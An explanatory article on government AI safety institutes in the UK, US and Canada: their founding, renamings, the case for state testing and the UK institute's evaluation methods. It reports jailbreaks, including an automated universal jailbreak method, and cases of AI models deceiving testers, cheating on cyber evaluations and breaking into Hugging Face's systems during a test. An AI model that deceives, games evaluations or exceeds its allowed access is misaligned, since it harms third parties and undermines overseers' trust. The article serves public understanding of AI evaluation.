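# Government AI safety institutes: why states test AI models themselves, and how their testing compares with that of companies, independent evaluators and academics

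## What is a government AI safety institute, and which countries have one?

An AI safety institute is a state-funded technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British government set up its institute in November 2023, and GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the world's first with public backing. The United States announced its own in the same week, and Canada followed a year later. Several other countries in Asia and Europe have since set up similar bodies.

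Most of these bodies are small. They are part of a ministry or a public laboratory and employ machine learning engineers, security researchers and biologists. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares their work to car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. An AI safety institute similarly tests AI models and often publishes its findings, but it generally cannot set standards that companies must meet.

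### What the institutes test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training the model to refuse them and using filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous material.

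Capability evaluations measure what an AI model is able to do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute lists among its research areas the question of how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks. To test this, evaluators can give a model a practice computer network with weaknesses in it and record how far into the network the model gets.

Evaluations of behaviour test what a model does when it has some freedom in how to act. Testers might put a model in charge of a simulated company's email, arrange for it to make a mistake, and count how often it reports the mistake and how often it covers it up. The model is able to send an honest email, so the test measures how reliably it behaves as its makers intended, the problem researchers call alignment.

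Evaluations of safeguards test whether people can get a model to help with things it is meant to refuse. Testers take the version of the model that the public will use and ask it, for example, how to make a toxin, disguising the request or repeating it many times. A trick that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

It matters whether a published result comes from a test of a model's capabilities or of its safeguards, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the model's risk. A model that writes excellent malware but has strong safeguards may do less damage in public use than a weaker model with none. Testers often switch off safeguards when measuring capabilities, to find out what the model could do if the protections failed.

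Some evaluations measure people along with the model. In November 2026 the US center put out a draft guide on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have the AI's help, compared with people who do not. ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI, explained below.)

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its public release, when a bad result can still delay the release or prompt a fix. Institutes depend on access agreements with companies to test these unreleased models. They also test models that are already public, and they don't need the developer's permission if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The US center has assessed such models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

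Developers also test their own models. Self-assessment means this testing and the developer's published account of the results, usually in a system card, a document released alongside the model. Independent evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, belong to neither the developer nor the government.

### How the institutes came about

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there acknowledging that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, used the summit to launch the UK institute, which grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London that week. It was set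 up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement science agency.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments announced an international network of institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. Canada joined before it had an institute, and launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024. The network first met that month in San Francisco.

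The number of institutes depends on what counts as one. Japan opened a dedicated body in February 2024, attached to a public agency for information technology, and South Korea opened one that November inside a state research laboratory. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. France created a body in early 2025 to coordinate agencies it already had, and at about the same time India announced a hub-and-spoke institute, with much of the work going to universities. Australia announced an institute in November 2025. The EU's member of the international network of institutes is the European Commission's AI Office, which is a regulator and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models.

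China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is looser still. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and is a coalition of universities, state research bodies and laboratories that represents China abroad on AI safety. It is less clear whether the association itself tests models or only its members do. Reports also mention institutes in Germany, Brazil and Israel, but these are best treated as unconfirmed until each has a founding date, a host and some published testing.

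### The changes of name

The two oldest institutes have both dropped the word "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

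Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" with the new name, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. But the government also announced a new team to study criminal misuse and said, in a statement quoted by GovInsider, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The UK government's press release said the institute would also work more closely with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

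Judging by the institute's later research list, Kyle was mostly right about continuity. In mid-2026 the list still covered alignment, the control of systems that may not behave as intended, the use of AI to influence people's views, and the resilience of society as AI spreads. These topics go well beyond security in the ordinary sense. As the government had said, bias was not on the list.

The first American renaming came with more of a political argument. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The center was to be industry's main point of contact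 in the federal government for testing. Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also given jobs that a safety institute would not obviously have: assessing adversaries' AI systems, tracking international competition, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

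The center kept testing models after the change. Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. By December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* told prospective recruits that leading companies voluntarily worked with the center to evaluate their most capable models before deployment.

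The United States renamed its institute for the second time in autumn 2026, calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This came after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in all official communications, the Hindustan Times reported in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). President Trump explained that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" and that the new term is more accurate, according to Giella in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

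Outside the US government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A reader who meets "SI evaluations" in a recent American document should take it to mean evaluations of AI, nothing more exotic. Existing legal definitions stay as they were for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

The center's duties barely changed either. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the six items from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other visible edit replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with references to NIST staff in general. The 2026 renaming therefore looks like a change of wording, whereas the 2025 renaming came with a change of purpose.

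Canada's institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so the acronym in a document from 2025 or 2026 may refer to either country's body.

### The UK, the US and Canada compared

| | UK institute | US center | Canada's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 (announced) | November 2024 |
| Host | Cabinet Office, under a transfer announced in July 2026; previously the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
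| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million | About C$10 million (C$50 million over five years, in the 2024 federal budget) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Not known; the Associated Press calls the center "tiny" | Not known |
| Main task | Testing frontier models before and after release; research on risks and remedies | Voluntary testing for national security risks; assessing foreign models; guidelines and voluntary standards | Funding and carrying out safety research; joint testing with other countries; guidance |
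| Legal powers | None to demand access or stop a release | None to demand access or stop a release; works through voluntary agreements | None to demand access or stop a release |

The UK entry for host reflects a reorganisation announced on 22 July 2026, when the government said it would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and share out its functions. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), states that responsibility for the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister. On 30 November, the web page footer beneath a public letter from the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), still named the old department, probably because the page had not been updated. The Cabinet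 Office had already announced a senior appointment at the institute in September. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that the institute's chief technology officer would step back from that full-time post and become its vice-chair.

The US center's budget is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press, although nearly all the developers that matter most to either body are American. The comparison is rough because neither budget captures everything its institute can draw on. The US center coordinates with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, and its brief covers only unclassified evaluations, so some government testing may take place elsewhere and on other budgets. The UK institute reports that it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can mobilise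 over £15 million in research grants. Even a generous allowance for the US center's outside resources seems unlikely to close the gap.

The US center also lacks a permanent director. In April 2026 a new director was hired and fired within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

Canada's institute is organised differently from the other two. It relies on the National Research Council of Canada, a federal research agency, for much of its in-house science, and pays outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity. Its government-directed projects include testing and advice to developers and the public. It takes synthetic content used for impersonation and fraud as seriously as dangerous systems. It does not list pre-deployment testing of frontier models, the activity for which the UK institute is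 best known, among its tasks.

### What "independent" means here

People often call these institutes independent, and the Associated Press describes the US center as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Here "independent" can only mean independent of the developers. Unlike a company that tests its own product, an institute does not sell AI models, and its budget does not depend on whether a particular model ships on time.

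None of the three is independent of government. Ministers or cabinet secretaries decide where in government each one sits, and they have also renamed the British and American ones and changed their priorities. The UK institute describes itself as "in the heart of the UK government", and until September 2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

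## Why did governments not leave safety testing to the companies?

Before the Bletchley summit, developers tested their own models and briefed officials on the risks (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). A week before the summit, Sunak objected that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and said "We should not rely on them marking their own homework" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). This was a slight overstatement. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that the UK government sent to Parliament the next month, says that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, which implies that some took place elsewhere.

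Sunak chose to have the government learn to test the models itself rather than "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

The speeches and founding papers of the British, American and Canadian governments contain five arguments for governments to test AI models themselves. Most of them support testing by anyone independent of the developers. Only one, about secret knowledge, is a reason for a government in particular to do it.

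### Developers profit from release

A developer earns money from a model only once customers can use it, and any delay helps its rivals. The same company decides how thoroughly to test the model, how to interpret unclear results and whether bad results should delay the launch. It therefore has a reason to test lightly and to treat unclear results as good ones, so the public should not have to rely on its word alone.

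Sunak spoke of companies' incentives to build the best models quickest. Harris (2023) was blunter in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies.

The financial stakes have grown since. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its precautions were sufficient for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each may have been right about its own models, but nobody could confirm that from their statements.

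A company's results may still be correct despite its conflict of interest, and companies also want to find faults before their customers do. The conflict of interest alone does not require testing by a state body, because a university or a charity would have no stake in a release either. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting investment from the companies they test.

### What OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show about self-assessment

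OpenAI provided some of the best evidence for self-assessment. In early August 2026 it announced that its own evaluations "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model went on sale in September as GPT-6 Astra.

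OpenAI then confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what testers had asked of it without checking back. OpenAI gave up a model that observers had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

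So a developer's own tests can stop a release, apparently without any order from a regulator. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. It is also hard to know how typical the case is, because a cancelled launch makes the news, while a model released after too little testing may attract no attention until something goes wrong.

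A developer's own testers work for the developer, which decides what they may tell outsiders. Government testers do not depend on the developer's goodwill to keep their jobs.

### Officials cannot make policy on what only companies can measure

Governments have to decide whether to legislate on AI, how to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks, and what to prepare for next. Those decisions depend on what the models can do, and in 2023 the developers held most of that knowledge. The UK government wrote that the developers' testing followed no common standard and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. It concluded that the state needed its own people to measure the models. The UK institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

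The government started with little AI expertise. When Ian Hogarth joined it in June 2023, the department responsible for technology had one AI researcher, he recalled in the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report. Sunak had learned about the technology that year at a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They told him that its abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. They may well have been right, but their companies were developing the technology. By the time of Hogarth's report, less than a year after he arrived, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

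A government could also get information by requiring companies to hand it over. In the speech that announced the US institute, Harris said that developers would have to submit their safety test results to the federal government. But an official who receives the results needs to know whether the test was hard enough to be informative, and people learn to judge that mostly by running tests. This is a strong argument for having technical experts in government, but a weaker one for having the government repeat every test a company has already done.

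Testing also gives governments only part of what companies know about their models. The UK institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times.

Competition law and the protection of trade secrets limit what developers can tell each other about risks. The founding paper also suggested that a public institute trusted by several developers could pass on warnings that they could not easily exchange directly.

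### Harms fall on people who are not customers

If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers even if it has never bought anything from the model's developer. The developer bears only part of the damage, so it has reason to spend less on testing than the tests are worth to society. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

Suppose a test costs £1 million and would prevent £10 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear £500,000. The developer would lose £500,000 by running the test, although society as a whole would gain £9 million. Someone else therefore has to pay for the test or make the developer run it.

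Melika Carroll of the Canadian developer Cohere said that startups were more likely to take part in evaluations that focused on issues their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). Few customers choose a chatbot based on whether it could help someone else make a pathogen.

In the summer of 2026, the testing itself harmed outsiders. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US body in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, describes the most serious case in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). During an evaluation of its hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff noticed the break-in and stopped it, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. Anthropic and Meta also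 disclosed break-ins during tests.

These incidents show that AI developers can harm third parties, but they don't show that government testers would be more careful. A public body with poorly isolated test computers could do the same damage.

Another, more theoretical objection is that taxpayer-funded testing relieves some very rich companies of a cost, whereas the usual remedy for an externality is to make the company pay for the harm, through liability or a tax. A levy on developers could fund the institutes and remove this objection, but the British, American and Canadian governments fund theirs from public budgets.

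### Only states hold some of the necessary knowledge

Governments have to run some of the tests themselves because those tests require secrets that they will not give to every company that trains a model. When a model gives a confident answer about making a nerve agent, for example, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult in practice to judge whether the answer would help anyone. States keep much of that knowledge secret, along with some methods of cyberattack.

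Sunak said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and the founding paper repeated the claim. This is too strong, because a government can give security clearance to a company's staff or to a contractor, and many of the best hackers work in private firms. *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, makes the more careful claim that some evaluations may be open only to government bodies with the authority to handle sensitive information.

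Access to classified information is the best reason for a state to be involved in testing, because an independent charity could not replace the state in that role. However, this reason applies only to a limited set of risks, because testing whether a model lies to its user or gives biased advice does not require classified information.

The argument also does not quite fit the US center, which leads only unclassified evaluations, although the US government does use secret tests. According to Taylor, an executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to define which models the order covers.

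Secrecy also limits public accountability. The UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations", but its institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Other people have to trust the institute much as they would otherwise have to trust a developer.

### People will not adopt what they do not trust

Canada stressed an economic reason, which was that public trust would lead more people to adopt AI and adoption would raise productivity. "If you want people to adopt it, they need to have trust," said François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, at the launch of Canada's institute, as quoted in CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety*. The official explanation for creating the institute, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), also began with public trust. Remarks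 published by the Senate of Canada likewise linked the pace of adoption to trust.

The argument assumes that distrust holds back the use of AI, that a public institute's work would reduce it, and that more use makes the country richer. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed, and distrust may deter a hospital or a bank more than someone trying a chatbot at home. The UK institute's founding paper already mentioned accelerating public adoption of AI in November 2023, before the institute had tested a new model.

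It is also unclear how an institute would create that trust. Carroll told Hemmadi that business customers might want a seal of approval from their own country's regulator. But the UK government said from the start that its institute would not designate any system as "safe". When Canada launched its institute, it had not yet decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access to models before release.

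An institute that aims to build trust in AI so that more people adopt it may hesitate to publish alarming results. The argument from trust is stronger if the aim is to help people trust the systems that deserve it. An institute that does this well will sometimes slow adoption.

### The emphasis moved to security and competition

National security was a reason from the start, but in 2023 it was one of many. Sunak promised that the UK institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Harris asked for a definition of AI safety that covered the "full spectrum". Her examples included a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce was still presenting safety as good for industry, with the phrase "safety fosters innovation".

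The UK dropped bias from the list in February 2025, when it renamed its institute. Kyle justified the change to Parliament by saying that the abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months, and that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on serious risks. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He still had one concern beyond ordinary security, which was that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also made an argument close to Canada's, that the institute would boost public confidence and so drive the uptake of AI.

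The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, criticised the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the partnership as a turn towards the use of frontier AI by the military and security services, which the group considers risky in itself. Kyle had described a narrower purpose, assessing dangerous scientific capabilities, though working closely with a defence ministry could lead to military and security use too.

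The American change went further, because the government stopped presenting the companies as the problem. Harris had warned about firms that put profit first. In a June 2025 statement, Howard Lutnick instead blamed censorship and regulation, and directed the center to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move from public accountability and long-term risk towards speed and global competitiveness.

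This gave government testing a new purpose, to learn how good foreign models are and whether they are safe to use. That may be a good reason to test, but it has little to do with whether American companies can test their own products.

Canada changed least. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) still calls security and safety "paramount" and still presents building trust as part of the case for AI.

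### How far the comparison with cars and medicines goes

Governments check cars and medicines, as supporters of public testing often point out, but companies do much of the testing in those industries too. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, while a public agency writes the standards and can order a recall. Drug companies usually run and pay for the clinical trials of their own products, and another agency examines the trial data and can refuse to approve a drug.

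There is no accepted score for AI models that separates tolerable help with virology from too much. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Astra fell below a threshold the company had set itself. Tests in other industries are tied more closely to actual harm. In a crash test, a car hits a barrier at a set speed, and sensors in a dummy record forces that researchers have linked to injuries. Drug regulators compare benefits and side effects in actual patients. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that AI evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or confirm that its safeguards work.

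The product also changes too quickly. A new drug usually spends years in trials, and its molecule stays the same after approval. OpenAI launched three models in September 2026, by Gangwar's account, and had planned another for October. A test result applies to one version of a model with a particular set of tools and safeguards, and it may be out of date within months.

Taylor prefers a comparison with computer chips. A manufacturer that measures a chip wafer at every step of production, rather than testing it only at the end, learns where a fault arose and not just that the wafer failed, while there is still time to act. Taylor therefore wants government evaluators to work alongside the developers' engineers, and says the original US team had neither the money nor the access to do so. Working alongside engineers suits a fast-changing product better than a single inspection before launch,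 although evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may find it harder to stay independent of them.

### The case against a public body

Outside researchers, including academics in Italy who used poetry to get instructions related to bombs out of a model, regularly find dangerous gaps that the companies have missed, according to The New York Times. Sunak remarked that even the developers do not always understand what their models could become capable of. Critics can argue that developers still know their models best, because they have the training records, the engineers who built the system and far more computing power than any institute. This is a good reason for developers to test thoroughly, and no institute proposes to relieve them of that duty.

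Companies already have a reason to be careful, because a developer whose model causes a disaster will lose customers and face lawsuits. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some companies take this risk seriously.

Lawsuits come after the harm and depend on someone tracing it to its source. OpenAI took days to recognise its own system's attack, and a criminal using a model would try to hide the connection. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Customers, similarly, can punish only the failures they hear about. Public testing can support both lawsuits and pressure on a company's reputation by showing what a careful developer should have known.

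Some investors worried that the institutes would favour big companies. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital said in Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023) that a narrow focus on extreme risks could leave a few large firms in control of AI's future and shut out open-source development. Marc Warner, who ran the AI company Faculty, replied in effect that startups had little to fear because the institutes were interested in models that cost hundreds of millions to train. His answer holds as long as testing remains voluntary and limited to the most advanced models. If smaller developers had to take part, the cost would be a greater burden for them than for large firms.

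The most practical alternative is to let private evaluators test the models. In 2023 the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Sifted that she would rather see companies pool their research and safety efforts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since proposed a standards body that the frontier developers would fund. It would test models that companies submit voluntarily, up to thirty days before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

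Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The objection is serious, because a tester that depends on developers for its income shares some of their conflict of interest. But the stockbrokers' body works under a federal regulator, and an AI equivalent could do the same. Private testers also make mistakes. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta's model got into another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly.

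Governments could still use private evaluators. A government could pay them from public money, so that they would not depend on the developers, and give some of them security clearance. It would need its own experts to choose good evaluators and understand their results, and it would probably run the tests that depend on its most sensitive secrets itself.

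## How does an institute test a model, and does it have the means to do it well?

The fullest public account of the procedure is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK institute (AISI) published in October 2024. The models it had tested by then are now far behind the frontier, but its later work follows much the same steps. These steps are easiest to see in its tests of hacking ability, which it has documented in detail.

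### From a risk to a set of tasks

Staff begin an evaluation with risk modelling, in which they work out who might cause harm, what currently stops them and which ability in a model would remove that obstacle. They then design the test to fit. If the danger is a beginner who asks a chatbot for help, the test questions should reflect a beginner's limited knowledge, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. If the danger is a model that breaks into a company's computer systems on its own, testers need a network for it to attack, and they must not help it.

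In 2024 the institute chose its subjects mainly by how much harm was at stake. It also favoured areas where government has special expertise and avoided repeating other people's work. The subjects covered were chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on people and society, AI systems that act on their own, and safeguards.

The simplest tests are sets of questions. A second AI model marks the answers against a list of points written by an expert, and staff compare its marks with those of human markers. Question sets are cheap to run and cover many topics, but they don't resemble the way people use a model. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

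Testers usually measure a model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges. They hide a flag, typically a short piece of text, in a target computer, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. Software can check the answer, so the marking is not open to dispute. Most of these challenges test a narrow skill. To test whether a model can combine many skills, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to break into.

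Uplift studies, which measure how much the AI's help improves people's work, give more direct evidence about misuse. They take a long time, and testers need a harmless task that resembles the harmful one. The results are only as reliable as this resemblance, which the institute tries to confirm with subject experts.

### Getting the best out of the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a practice network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results so the model can continue. A poor scaffold or a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak.

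Elicitation means removing such handicaps. Testers try different instructions and settings, add tools, and sometimes train the model further on the subject. They aim to get close to what a determined attacker could achieve, but the institute admitted in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim that.

Elicitation also inflates a score if testers refine their instructions on the same tasks they later use for the test. The institute therefore keeps separate tasks for practice and for testing.

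Much of this testing depends on the developer's help. To measure capability, the institute wants a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and it wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It also wants to talk to the developer's own testers before and during testing.

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, a software package it developed and released publicly in the spring of 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for working on them and a method of scoring. Testers can swap in another model and leave everything else the same, so that a difference in scores comes from the models. Inspect also supplies ready-made scaffolds and can use a second model to score answers. The institute has since released dozens of finished evaluations for Inspect, along with tools for isolating a model from other computers during a test.

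Anyone can use Inspect, so a company or a university can repeat the tests that the institute publishes and look for mistakes in them, but not the tests it keeps secret. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published question about weapons might help a criminal, and a model trained on the answers will score too well.

### Scoring, checking and reporting

To interpret a model's score, the institute compares it with the scores of earlier models and of people, who may be experts or beginners depending on the risk. People's scores depend on how much time they have, whether they can search the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard, so a careless comparison can easily make the model look more capable than it is.

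A score can be too low or too high. AISI has noted that a pass rate is not enough, partly because software faults sometimes stop a model from finishing a task it could have solved. A model may also cheat by getting the mark without doing the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore study transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and have built software to help find the parts that need a closer look.

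The institute tries to settle most of the method before it gets the model. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the comparisons and the kinds of claims they expect to make, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan. This practice, which researchers call preregistration, makes it harder to search the results afterwards for something impressive, and it saves time when a release is close. Staff leave the final instructions and tool settings open because they cannot adjust them until they have the model.

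The amount of further testing depends on the early results. In the 2024 scheme, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they showed a worrying increase in ability, staff would spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as improving elicitation and finding new ways to attack the safeguards. The most serious cases called for a full team of experts and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several weeks.

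The institute described this scheme as an ideal it was still working towards. Its weak point is the first stage, because if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody will order the thorough ones.

The institute aims to report its results to the developer before release. It also publishes some of them.

### Testing the safeguards

To test safeguards, experts ask the public version of the model for help with the steps of a particular crime, or they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go. This work is slow, so in 2024 the institute's experts usually tried each scenario only once.

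Software can try many more attacks than human testers can. In February 2026 the institute described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. A safeguard that withstands a few experts for a week may still fail against an attacker who runs such a program for longer.

### How many attempts are enough

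Models behave partly at random, so the same model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Suppose that it solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

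p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One failed attempt to get round a safeguard shows very little, because the true success rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. If 10 attempts all fail, that upper limit falls to about 26%, and if 100 all fail, it falls to about 3%.

An attacker can often keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 50.

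A tester who makes 10 attempts at this task has a 60% chance of seeing no success and might report that the model cannot do it, even though a criminal who makes 50 attempts will probably succeed.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chance of success. A model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge may fail the fiftieth attempt for the same reason as the first. On a real network, failed attempts can also alert the defenders.

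### Why cheap tests understate cyber risk

A cheap test gives the model few attempts and cuts each one short. Testers usually limit how many tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) a model can use to read, reason, issue commands and check its work. If the model reaches the limit before finishing a task, the test records a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

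In July 2026 the institute warned that tests with such limits systematically understate what AI agents can do, especially the newer ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the warning. They used 12 models and seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, though not every model took every test. Each model made five attempts at a task under each set of conditions, with limits of between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt.

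For hacking, the researchers used existing results from 10 models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All 10 models were still improving when they reached the limit. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them, according to AISI's public summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*.

The institute also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 to 14 hours.

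The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter. A government that relied on tests with the lower limit would have underestimated what the models could do and overestimated how long it had to prepare.

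Long tasks are affected most, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. The institute estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Tasks vary widely around this trend, which the institute has checked only for hacking and software engineering.

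Extra tokens help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual published limits added about 12 percentage points on a set of only 12 advanced mathematics problems, and about as much on a broad exam of expert knowledge. The gain was only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks. In its summary, the institute reports a much larger gain for software, about 25%, because it measures the gain from 1 million tokens, while published tests often allow several times that.

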